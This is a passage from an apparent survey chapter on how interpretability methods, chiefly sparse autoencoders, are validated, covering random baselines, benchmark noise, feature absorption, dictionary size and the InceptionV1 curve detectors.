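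In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomized versions of each. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input. A third version was the model before training. As a control, they also fed the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that a repeated token got a different vector each time.

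They then scored how interpretable the latents were. A language model described each latent from texts on which it was active, then used the description to judge whether the latent was really active on marked tokens. For the largest model, the scores from the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction quality was often similar between the trained and randomized versions too.

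The measure that did separate them was the spread of each latent's activation over different tokens:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here each p is one token's share of the latent's total activation on its top examples. A latent that is active only on "great" has H = 0, and one that is equally active on eight words has H = 3. In the trained models H rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models H was generally lower and didn't rise in this way, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

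Random networks may produce interpretable latents because they preserve sparse structure already in their input. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of properties, such as which word is present, and D gives each property a direction. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, but left open which effect matters more. They point out that an SAE could be interpreting a random network faithfully, since even a random network does something simple to its input.

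The result is a problem for validation against probes when single words reveal the label. A latent that activates on "great" in a random transformer would agree with a sentiment probe on many film reviews. The agreement would be real, but it would come from the words in the reviews, not from anything the model had learned about sentiment.

In other comparisons, trained models clearly outperform random baselines. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, SAEs reconstructed most of the board from the trained model's activations but almost none of it from those of a model with random weights. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the data, because useful concepts in board games needn't be rare in the way words are. The difference may also arise because no single move reveals the whole board, so a model has to compute the position from many moves. Heap and colleagues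 also found a clearer gap between trained and random models in small language models than in large ones, which fits an earlier Anthropic result on one-layer transformers.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized part of the SAE instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. Training adjusts only the encoder.
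- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as long as its cosine similarity with its starting value stays at 0.8 or more.
- The frozen encoder keeps the encoder's weights random. Training adjusts the thresholds for activation and the decoder.

They trained these SAEs on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, using 500 million tokens of web text for each. The main designs were BatchTopK and JumpReLU, with some results for ReLU and TopK. The table shows averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 160 active latents per token. Probing scores are accuracies, where guessing gives 0.5.

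| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The causal editing test, RAVEL, uses statements such as "Paris is in France". It copies some latent activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the country and at preserving the language.

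Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.87 for a baseline and 0.90 for the trained SAE. Latents in the baselines had descriptions such as "terms related to measurements and quantities". The frozen encoder did worse on this test, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but "come close" would be a fairer summary. In their headline comparisons, the baselines score 0.87 against the trained SAEs' 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. The baseline's probing score comes from the frozen decoder and its editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. No single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on everything, and picking the best of several for each test favors the baselines. Across both layers of Gemma, the Llama layer and the two main designs, the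 trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, the other comparisons could easily have missed real differences.

Even if a baseline only comes close to the trained SAE's level of agreement, that agreement is weak evidence for validation. Suppose a trained SAE has a good match for 75 of 100 probes and a baseline has one for 70. The likelihood ratio in favor of the SAE having learned something is then 75/70, or about 1.07. This raises a probability of 0.3 to only about 0.31, compared with 0.63 in the earlier worked example.

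### How random the baselines are

Both baselines with a frozen decoder still have a trained encoder, and probing uses only the latent activations that the encoder produces. A latent in the frozen-decoder SAE can therefore learn to detect sentiment even though its decoder direction is random, so 0.69 is not an untrained method's score. The frozen encoder is the better null baseline for probing. It scored 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE, so it achieved a little over 60% of the trained SAE's improvement.

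The soft-frozen decoder also has more freedom than it might seem. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out latents that point exactly along the feature. But a latent made of 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction is permitted, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, about six times the best match expected by chance. The baseline can therefore learn a good deal about features.

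A stricter version partly addresses this objection. When the researchers required a cosine of at least 0.95 with the starting direction, the learned part could have a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the scores were still 0.68 for editing and 0.64 for single-latent probing.

On the editing test, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to move Paris to Japan but would preserve every other fact. On the later Gemma layer and on Llama, trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above the score for doing nothing, so a baseline that matches them there shows little. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing at probing, yet it scored 0.485 for editing. The layer 12 results are more informative, and there the soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE. This may be because the test trains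 a mask that selects which latents to copy, and with thousands of latents to select from, training may find a combination that works even in a poor dictionary.

### Weak metrics, weak SAEs or informative random directions

Researchers who work on improving SAEs have also criticized the metrics. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests and the source of the probing and editing tests above. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different seeds. On single-latent probing, two single runs had to differ by 0.035 to be reliably different. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was smaller, at 0.029. Korznikov and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging over three seeds, but their trained SAEs also varied from seed to seed by about as much as the gap.

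A newer version of the probing test uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five, and can detect a difference as small as 0.004. Running the frozen baselines on it would show much more clearly how far training improves on them. Noise can't fully explain the results, though, because the editing score barely changed when Chanin reran it on one SAE.

Chanin also found that two other SAEBench metrics, which measure how removing latents affects probes, fell during training when the test removed 500 latents. By those metrics, a barely trained SAE would score higher than a fully trained one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso likewise argue in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) that tests on language models are too noisy to tell better SAE designs from worse ones. Korznikov and colleagues largely agree, and describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as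 a paradigm".

They also have some evidence that SAEs learn little. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting values. They suspect that training mainly makes small adjustments to a random dictionary. On artificial data with known features, most SAE designs reconstructed the data well but recovered few of the features.

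But the repeatability results count against the idea that all latents stay near their starting values. Suppose two SAEs with different seeds each have a latent made of 0.8 times a random direction plus 0.6 times the same feature. The random parts are almost perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is about 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36 for the latents as a whole. That is well below Paulo and Belrose's threshold of 0.7, which 30% of latents on Llama 3 8B met. Those latents must have moved much further than the soft-frozen decoder allows, though the other 70% might not have.

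A defender of SAEs could also argue that SAEs learn features in groups, so that several latents together capture what no single latent does. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer latents individually, and that the baselines did nearly as well with five latents. The best baseline scored 3% to 8% below the trained SAE across their main experiments. In the table, however, the gap is wider with five latents (0.05) than with one (0.03), which slightly supports the objection.

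The remaining possibility is that random dictionaries carry much of the structure of the data. With frozen decoder directions drawn evenly from all directions, the SAE explains 43% of the variance. Drawing them to match how real activations vary raises this to 57%, though each direction is still random. So part of the baseline's score comes from the overall shape of the activations, which any method trained on them would also pick up. This explanation is compatible with the weakness of the metrics, and together they probably account for most of the results. A metric that gives a high score for capturing this overall shape can't show that an SAE has found individual features.

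### Massive activations as a common cause

Massive activations are one part of this shape that could affect many methods at once. In many transformers, a few entries of the activation vector take these enormous values at a few tokens, often the first one in the text. They seem to give attention heads a default place to attend to. Delisle and Tan studied ten language models and found that, in the middle layers, massive activations cause 70% to 99.9% of the variance to lie along one direction, the first principal component.

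This direction can make reconstruction look much better than it is. Write w for its share of the variance. If an SAE reconstructs this direction almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of the remaining variance ≈ unexplained share of the total / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction. Two SAEs could therefore agree almost perfectly on reconstruction quality because both reproduce that direction.

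The same direction also makes the most important latents unstable. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model's predictions got when they switched it off. In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in an SAE trained with another seed, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. This happens because an SAE can build the dominant direction in many ways. For example, two latents with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of 1, add up to (1.2, 0). Their second entries cancel, so another SAE can use a different cancelling pair to get the same sum. Switching off one latent of a pair makes the predictions much worse because the other's second entry is no longer cancelled.

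Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that reappeared with another seed rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Leaving latents partly aligned with the direction out of the ranking worked nearly as well. It also improved editing in some models. In Pythia-1.4B, changing the activations of five selected latents switched the model between "is" and "are" as intended in 31.9% of cases, up from none.

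Massive activations could make different interpretability methods agree, though Delisle and Tan didn't test this. In the example with 23 entries, two nearly perpendicular directions gave correlated scores because both scores depended on the dominant entry. The scores of a probe and an SAE latent could correlate for the same reason, especially if a researcher computes the correlation over every token, including the first.

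The danger seems smaller for predictions of labelled properties. On four text classification tasks, removing the dominant direction changed the average accuracy of probes on 20 SAE latents by less than one percentage point in every model. A researcher can check any case by removing the direction and comparing the methods again. Leaving out the first token is easier but less dependable. It cut the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

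### Dead salmon and explicit null hypotheses

Randomizing the whole network might not expose this confound, because massive activations come from learned weights. They would still be in the input to a frozen SAE on the trained model. The choice of what to randomize therefore depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should name that explanation and test it explicitly.

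The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false positives.

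The paper proposes a simple test. Run the method on the real model and record its score, which could be a probe's accuracy or the agreement between two methods. Then run the same method on B randomized versions of the model and calculate

p = (1 + number of randomized versions that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 randomized versions score at least as high as the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty versions are enough to bring p below 0.05 if none scores as high as the real model.

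The paper applied this test to probes on BERT, using 1,000 film-review sentences and 100 randomized models. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none were statistically distinguishable from probes on the randomized models. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a sentence lets even a random network pass on which words it contained, so the probe's accuracy on sentiment isn't evidence that training created the representation. BERT may still represent sentiment, but validating an SAE against such a probe would show agreement with a result that random networks also produce.

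Interventions can beat a random baseline much more clearly. Patching along Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction reversed most predictions on template prompts, while patching along a random direction reversed none.

Some researchers would rather improve the methods than add statistical tests. The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as restricting what a probe can learn, are themselves statistical remedies, and that stating them as such makes it easier to apply them consistently. Its proposal can take little compute for a method that works on an existing model, since shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations doesn't require retraining the model. SAEs can require more compute. Each of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so 20 random baselines would take about 240 hours. Feeding rotated activations to a trained SAE is much faster,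 but it would probably degrade the SAE so badly that almost any real result would beat the baseline.

Beating a random baseline also can't show which of several explanations is right. The paper gives the example of a model with two internal components, A and B, that both copy the input, and an output that is on if either of them is on. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. Two methods could agree completely on A and beat every randomized model, but both miss B. Switching on A alone while the input is off, then B alone, shows that either one can turn the output on.

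## Whether success on known concepts carries over to new ones

If an SAE matches a sentiment probe far better than any random baseline, this agreement validates it only for sentiment, for which researchers already have a probe. They build SAEs mainly to find properties for which they have none, so they have no earlier result to compare with where they most need the new method.

### The reply from calibration

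Scientists face this problem with every instrument that measures something new, and they usually deal with it by calibration. A laboratory checks a thermometer in melting ice and boiling water, then trusts it at the temperatures in between. By the same reasoning, if an SAE has latents for sentiment, past tense and the pieces on a chessboard, researchers have some reason to trust its other latents.

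*Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarizes a long dispute over how much calibration can establish. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that physicists call an instrument good because it gives good results, and call the results good because they came from a good instrument. In his view, calibration alone can't break this circle, and physicists end it through an agreement that comes from outside the experiment. The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that calibration is a reasonable way to validate results independently of their interpretation.

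One case that Collins and Franklin disagreed about was the early search for gravitational waves. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with large metal bars. Physicists calibrated such bars with electrical pulses of known size, which was useful only if a pulse affected a bar the same way a gravitational wave would. Collins held that physicists could have kept contesting whether it did, while Franklin held that they had considered the question and answered it adequately.

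Calibrating a method on known cases works only if they resemble the unknown ones in whatever determines whether the method succeeds. For SAEs, one such factor is probably how common a feature is. Suppose 20% of a model's features are common and the rest are rare, and an SAE has a good latent for 90% of the common ones but only 20% of the rare ones. The SAE then captures 34% of all features. But if 48 of the 50 properties for which researchers have probes are common, it will match about 87% of them. That score is correct for those 50 properties but far too high as an estimate for the model's other features.

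### How known concepts differ from unknown ones

Known concepts tend to be common, because a researcher needs many examples to train a probe. SAEs also favor common features, since a latent reduces the reconstruction error only on inputs where its feature is present. If two features are equally large when present, but one is present on 1% of tokens and the other on 0.01%, a latent for the common one reduces the average error 100 times as much. This may be why the SAE trained on general text, which contains few harmful instructions, reconstructed the refusal direction badly. Researchers can test the effect of frequency more directly with artificial data, where they can set how often each feature occurs.

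Known concepts also have names, and people can label them. A model might well represent some mixture of tone, topic and position that helps it predict the next token but has no short description. Annotators couldn't label it, so no one would have a probe for it, and agreement with existing probes would be little evidence that SAEs find such features.

Researchers can choose known cases that are closer to the unknown ones. Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) did this for images in *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*. They hope to find visual traits that biologists have not yet described. Nobody can score a search for such traits, so they tested whether SAEs rediscover known ones without labels.

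One study trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the activations of DINOv3, an image model, and compared the latents with ADE20K, a set of photographs in which people have outlined objects of many classes. It scored each latent by average precision, which is high if the image patches on which the latent is most active mostly belong to the class. For 26% of the classes, some latent scored at least 0.3, while the best of three older methods reached this score for only 8%. The SAE still had no latent that met this fairly modest standard for about three-quarters of the known classes. Matryoshka training raised the share of classes found to about 40%.

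Their last experiment came closer to a real search. It used pairs of *Heliconius* butterfly subspecies that mimic each other. For each latent, Beattie and colleagues took its highest activation anywhere in each image and calculated how well this separated the two subspecies:

selectivity = 2 × |AUC − 0.5|

The most selective latents consistently included ones for traits that experts use to tell the subspecies apart, although Beattie and colleagues had supplied only the subspecies' names. This is a better guide to how the method would perform on new traits than finding objects in photographs, because a biologist looking for a new trait would also start with two groups and ask how they differ. But experts have probably described the most visible differences first, so undescribed traits may be harder to find. The researchers leave the discovery of new traits to future work.

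### Gaps that the best examples do not show

A latent can match a known concept well and still miss some cases completely. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced many such gaps to absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases. They studied it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction s and the word "short" by a direction t, both of length one and perpendicular to each other. Leaving aside everything else in the activation, most words that start with S produce s, and "short" produces s + t. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

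| Dictionary | Active on other S words | Active on "short" | Sum of activations on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | s, at 1 | s at 1 and t at 1 | 2 |
| Absorption | s, at 1 | (s + t)/√2, at 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training favors absorption because it has the lower penalty and the reconstruction error is zero in both cases. A penalty on the number of active latents has the same effect, because absorption activates one latent on "short" instead of two. The SAE can keep the general latent inactive on "short" by giving it the encoder row s − t, which produces 1 for most S words and 0 for "short".

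Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. The researchers then made one feature occur only alongside another, without changing how often it occurred, and the SAE absorbed the general feature into the latent for the specific one. An SAE can therefore fail even under the conditions it is designed for, where every feature is a direction and few are present at a time.

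"A is for Absorption" traces an example in a public SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 is active on variants of "short" instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction.

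To test whether the model uses this contribution, the researchers prompted it for the first letter of "short" and measured the gap between the logit for S and the average logit for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 changed this gap far more than switching off any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore relied on the part of latent 1085 that points along the probe's direction, even though a reader of the latent's top examples would describe it as a latent for one word.

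Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They probably undercount it, because they count a word only if all the main latents for its first letter are inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest.

Researchers can find the gap at "short" only because they know the first letter of every word. For an unknown concept, they would read the texts on which a latent is most active. For latent 6510, those texts would contain words that start with S, so the description would look right, and none of the examples would show the words the latent misses. Missing such a gap matters much more for a latent that seems to track deception but is inactive on one kind of deception.

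The usual measures of absorption need a probe, so they don't help with unknown concepts. *SAEBench* (2025) compares latents with a probe direction it calls the "ground truth". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from first letters to families of concepts, but its scores for letters still cover only words a probe classified correctly.

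Chanin and colleagues suggest a possible test that needs no labels. Absorption makes a latent's encoder row differ from its decoder column. In the worked example, the encoder row is s − t and the decoder column is s, and their cosine similarity is 0.71. A researcher could search a dictionary for such mismatches, but absorption isn't their only possible cause. For example, an encoder may have to subtract the effect of exclamation marks to measure sentiment correctly.

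### When a match on one dataset fails on another

Heindrich and colleagues studied a more abstract concept, answerability, or whether a model can answer a question from what it has read or already knows. They searched an SAE with about 131,000 latents on a chat version of Gemma 2 for latents that track answerability, using 2,000 questions from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. They tested the best latents and an ordinary linear probe on other kinds of question. The table shows the results for the later of two layers.

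| Test data | Example of an unanswerable question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | A date that the passage doesn't mention | About 80% accuracy for the best latents and 90% for the probe |
| IDK | Where an arrest took place, when the passage doesn't say | A few latents matched the probe |
| BoolQ | A yes-or-no question with the wrong passage | Poor results |
| Equations | n × t, when only n and u have values | Several latents and the probe did well |
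| Celebrities | The age of an invented person | A few latents did well and the probe did badly |

When the researchers repeated the search on each dataset separately, they found an SAE latent with more than 80% accuracy every time. But these were often not the latents that the search on SQuAD had selected. Combining several latents improved accuracy on SQuAD, but on the other datasets the combinations did no better than the best single latent.

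The probe was not a reliable standard either. Probes trained on different samples from SQuAD had very similar directions, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely. A researcher who compared a latent with one of these probes might have reached a different conclusion with another.

Heindrich and colleagues attribute the failures to SAE training and to the standard way of searching for latents. But Gemma may have no general feature for answerability. Noticing that a passage omits a date and failing to recognize a name could be separate computations, and an SAE would then be right to have separate latents for them. Patching might help decide between these explanations. If changing a latent found on SQuAD also made the model stop answering questions about celebrities, the two tasks would share a mechanism that the accuracy scores did not reveal.

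For simpler concepts, the latent can be more clearly at fault. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that detected "living room" in English but not in French. They first suspected that the other latents in the SAE probe were responding to accidental patterns in the training data. But when they kept only the most relevant of the probe's eight latents, the AUC on French sentences rose by just 0.024, far less than it had fallen from English to French.

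### Dictionaries that divide the same activations differently

Changing the dictionary size can also change which concepts an SAE matches. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether SAEs find a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. Using SAEs of eight sizes on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, they inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If an added latent improved the reconstruction, it carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If it made the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already had latents for the same information, so the combined SAE represented it twice.

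Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in a smaller SAE with 768 latents, so the smaller SAE was incomplete. One of the 657 activated on the phrase "make sure", and its most similar latents in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3.

Larger SAEs combined properties that smaller SAEs kept apart, so they weren't simply more complete versions of the smaller ones. Leask and colleagues showed this by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people, German and words that start with a capital E. These parts closely resembled latents of small SAEs. The decomposition was approximate, explaining 55% of the variance in the directions.

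Their example of colored shapes shows how this affects a comparison with a probe. Suppose there are three colors and three shapes, and all nine combinations are equally common. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them on every input. A larger SAE can have a latent for each combination and use only one per input, which the sparsity penalty favors. Both SAEs describe every input exactly. A probe for "blue" perfectly matches a latent in the small SAE, but its best match in the larger SAE is a latent such as "blue square", which is active on only a third of blue inputs and so has an F1 of 0.5.

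This weakens the argument from calibration, because a researcher looking for rarer concepts will usually use a larger dictionary. The larger dictionary may fail to match probes that a smaller one matched, and the smaller one's success isn't evidence about latents that only the larger one has. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

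### Three explanations for a disagreement

When a latent and a probe disagree, either one may be wrong, or they may measure different things. For evidence, a researcher can ask people who don't know either method's answer to relabel the texts on which the two disagree, and can observe how the model behaves on those texts.

| Explanation | New labels for the disputed texts | Behavior of the model |
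|---|---|---|
| The new method is wrong | Agree with the reference result | Fits the reference result |
| The reference result is wrong | Agree with the new method | Fits the new method |
| They measure different things | Depend on the definition the annotators use | Changing each direction has a different effect |

Latent 6510 belongs in the first row, at least as a detector of words that start with S. "Short" starts with S, and the model spells it correctly. If the latent were only tracking some other property of S words, we would not expect another latent to carry the missing part of the "starts with S" direction on exactly this word.

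The grammar dataset CoLA, which has many doubtful labels, fits the second row. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the problem through an SAE latent, but later found that ordinary logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences. When the results of two methods contradict the same labels, a researcher has good reason to check the labels before blaming either method. The new labels are still necessary, because both methods could be making the same error.

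The colored shapes and Othello-GPT are both examples of the third row. In Othello-GPT, "black" and "mine" are different properties of a disc. Two methods can also agree while measuring different things. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that distinguished headlines published during Barack Obama's presidency from other headlines with an AUC of 0.78, but the latent was active on strings of numbers. A researcher who hadn't looked at the texts would have counted this as a match.

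The behavior column doesn't help when the model doesn't use a property, because the model's output then won't fit either method's description of that property. The researcher must rely on the labels alone.

An SAE's matches with earlier results are evidence for it only if mismatches could count against it. Researchers can nearly always explain away a mismatch by finding some difference in what the methods measure. They can guard against this by writing down in advance which property a latent should match, on which texts, and what score would count as a failure.

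### Judging SAEs by what they discover

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that tests on known concepts miss what SAEs are best at, which is discovering unknown ones. Simpler methods have beaten SAEs at detection and steering, where the researcher starts with a concept rather than looking for one. They call a concept unknown if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance as the answer to the question, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, an editor who knows what surprise is might not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

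One of the two main examples Peng and colleagues give is a method that Movva and colleagues developed for such questions. It trains an SAE on text embeddings, vectors that each summarize a whole text, and selects the latents that best predict an outcome such as clicks. A language model then describes each selected latent, and each description becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model or using topic models, and that human raters found them more helpful.

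Once the hypothesis is stated in words, annotators can label which headlines are about protests, and the researcher can test whether those labels predict clicks without using the SAE again. If absorption has left the latent inactive on some headlines about protests, the annotators can still label them correctly. The researcher needs the SAE only to suggest a hypothesis worth testing, so its success on known concepts doesn't have to carry over to new ones.

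The test needs fresh data, because a search through thousands of latents will find some that predict clicks in one sample by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore follows SAE-based hypothesis generation with a separate stage of statistical testing designed for large numbers of hypotheses.

Annotating headlines can confirm claims about headlines but not claims about a model's internals, such as the one in Peng and colleagues' other main example. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had a model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit", they found active units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it". This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and they confirmed it by intervening on the model. Without the intervention, they would have known only that the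 units were active.

Peng and colleagues' distinction explains the pattern of results less well than it first seems to, because the successes and failures they compare come from different projects and used different tools. Movva and colleagues' SAEs were trained on text embeddings, and Lindsey and colleagues used a related method that reconstructs the output of a later layer. Neither success shows that the SAEs that lost to probes would be good at discovery. The distinction could still be right, but a fair test would use the same SAEs for both kinds of task.

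Direct comparisons on discovery have given mixed results. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared SAEs with language models at proposing ways one model's outputs differ from those of others. A hypothesis passed if a judge confirmed that the trait's frequency differed by more than one percentage point. When the comparison involved many models, SAE hypotheses passed more often than the language models' hypotheses and together covered more of what was distinctive about the target model. With only two models, the SAE hypotheses' coverage was similar or slightly worse.

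*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) compared SAEs with HARP, an agent that uses retrieval and needs no training, on listing the concepts in a passage from the average of its activations. HARP's lists scored higher for both importance and coverage on two datasets. The SAEs had been trained in advance rather than on each dataset, which probably put them at a disadvantage but is how most people use them. Half of the scores compared the lists with concepts that human annotators had chosen, so even this test of discovery partly measured the recovery of known concepts.

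Checking discoveries afterwards also can't reveal what the SAE missed. This is a serious problem for an auditor who has to decide whether a hiring model is free of hidden biases, though it hardly matters to an editor who wants a few good headline ideas. The auditor can test every candidate bias the SAE turns up and still overlook one for which the SAE has no latent. Training a model with a deliberate bias would show whether the SAE can find that bias, but this is calibration again, and it helps only if the deliberate bias resembles the hidden ones.

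## When methods change faster than the results they are checked against

Researchers often validate one version of a method and then use another. An SAE checked against a sentiment probe may have had a ReLU encoder and 16,000 latents, while the one a colleague downloads two years later has a different activation function, a larger dictionary and different training text. Because both are called SAEs, readers can easily assume that evidence for the first also applies to the second. Researchers may also have revised the probe result in the meantime.

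InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014. Since 2020, researchers have first described the way it represents curves in terms of single neurons, then SAE latents, and then one continuous shape in activation space, though the network's weights have stayed the same.

### Neurons and latents that detect curves

InceptionV1 learned to detect curves although it was trained only to sort photographs into categories such as dog breeds. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) found ten neurons in an early layer, mixed3b, that respond to curves. Each neuron has a preferred orientation, and its activation falls gradually as the curve turns away from that orientation.

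One researcher labelled more than 800 image patches by hand without seeing how strongly one of these neurons had responded to them. The labels separated cleanly by activation, with clear curves at the highest activations. The researchers also drew artificial curves, some of which raised activations to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The evidence was weaker at low activations. The neuron was active on about 11% of patches, mostly weakly, and clear or imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of its total activation.

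Cammarata and colleagues wrote that the ten neurons together cover every orientation, but their plot of activation against orientation had two large gaps and some smaller ones. They attributed the gaps partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations. In a follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), they hand-built artificial curve neurons using an algorithm they had worked out from the network's weights. The artificial neurons responded to drawn curves much as the natural ones did.

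In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) then trained SAEs on five early layers and tested them with the same kind of drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known neurons, and others responded at orientations where no neuron did. The SAE also split one double curve neuron mainly into three latents, two for single curves and one for the double curve. With a higher sparsity penalty, the double-curve latent became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the double-curve latent was an artifact of the SAE and not a feature of the network. Gorton presents these results as examples, not as a systematic test of SAEs.

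Matching the known neurons was probably a fairly easy test. An SAE latent can match a neuron by copying it, which reduces sparsity only slightly if the neuron is inactive most of the time. The latents in the gaps are more impressive because the SAE could not have copied them from any single neuron.

Gorton later trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and found that many features are spread across the layer's branches, which look at image regions of different sizes. This corrected an assumption behind the original SAE, which covered only the branch containing most of the curve detectors. Even the latent most concentrated in that branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated, so the result for curves holds up fairly well, but single-branch SAEs would have missed parts of many other features.

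A network can also change by accident. Gorton used a software library's copy of InceptionV1, which had been converted from one programming framework to another. Small errors in the conversion significantly altered the network's behavior, and Gorton found and fixed them by comparing the copy with the original. Otherwise, Gorton would have checked latents from one network against neurons from another.

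A year later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) applied SAEs to later layers of the same network and cited Gorton's results as evidence that SAEs work on it. But unlike Gorton's SAEs, Bozoukov's used TopK instead of a sparsity penalty, had twice as many latents relative to the size of their input, and used the same weights for encoding and decoding. They also covered whole layers and were trained only on the ten largest activation vectors in each image. These changes are sensible, and training on whole layers follows directly from Gorton's correction, but Bozoukov didn't test the new SAEs on the curve detectors. Gorton's matches are therefore evidence for a method that differs from Bozoukov's in at least five ways.

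### From directions to blocks

In 2026 the reference result itself changed. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the neurons and the SAE latents both gave fragments of a single manifold, meaning a smooth shape such as a circle or the surface of a sphere. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, resembles a TopK SAE but groups the latents into blocks. With two or more latents per block, the reconstruction is

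ĥ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + D₃z₃ + …

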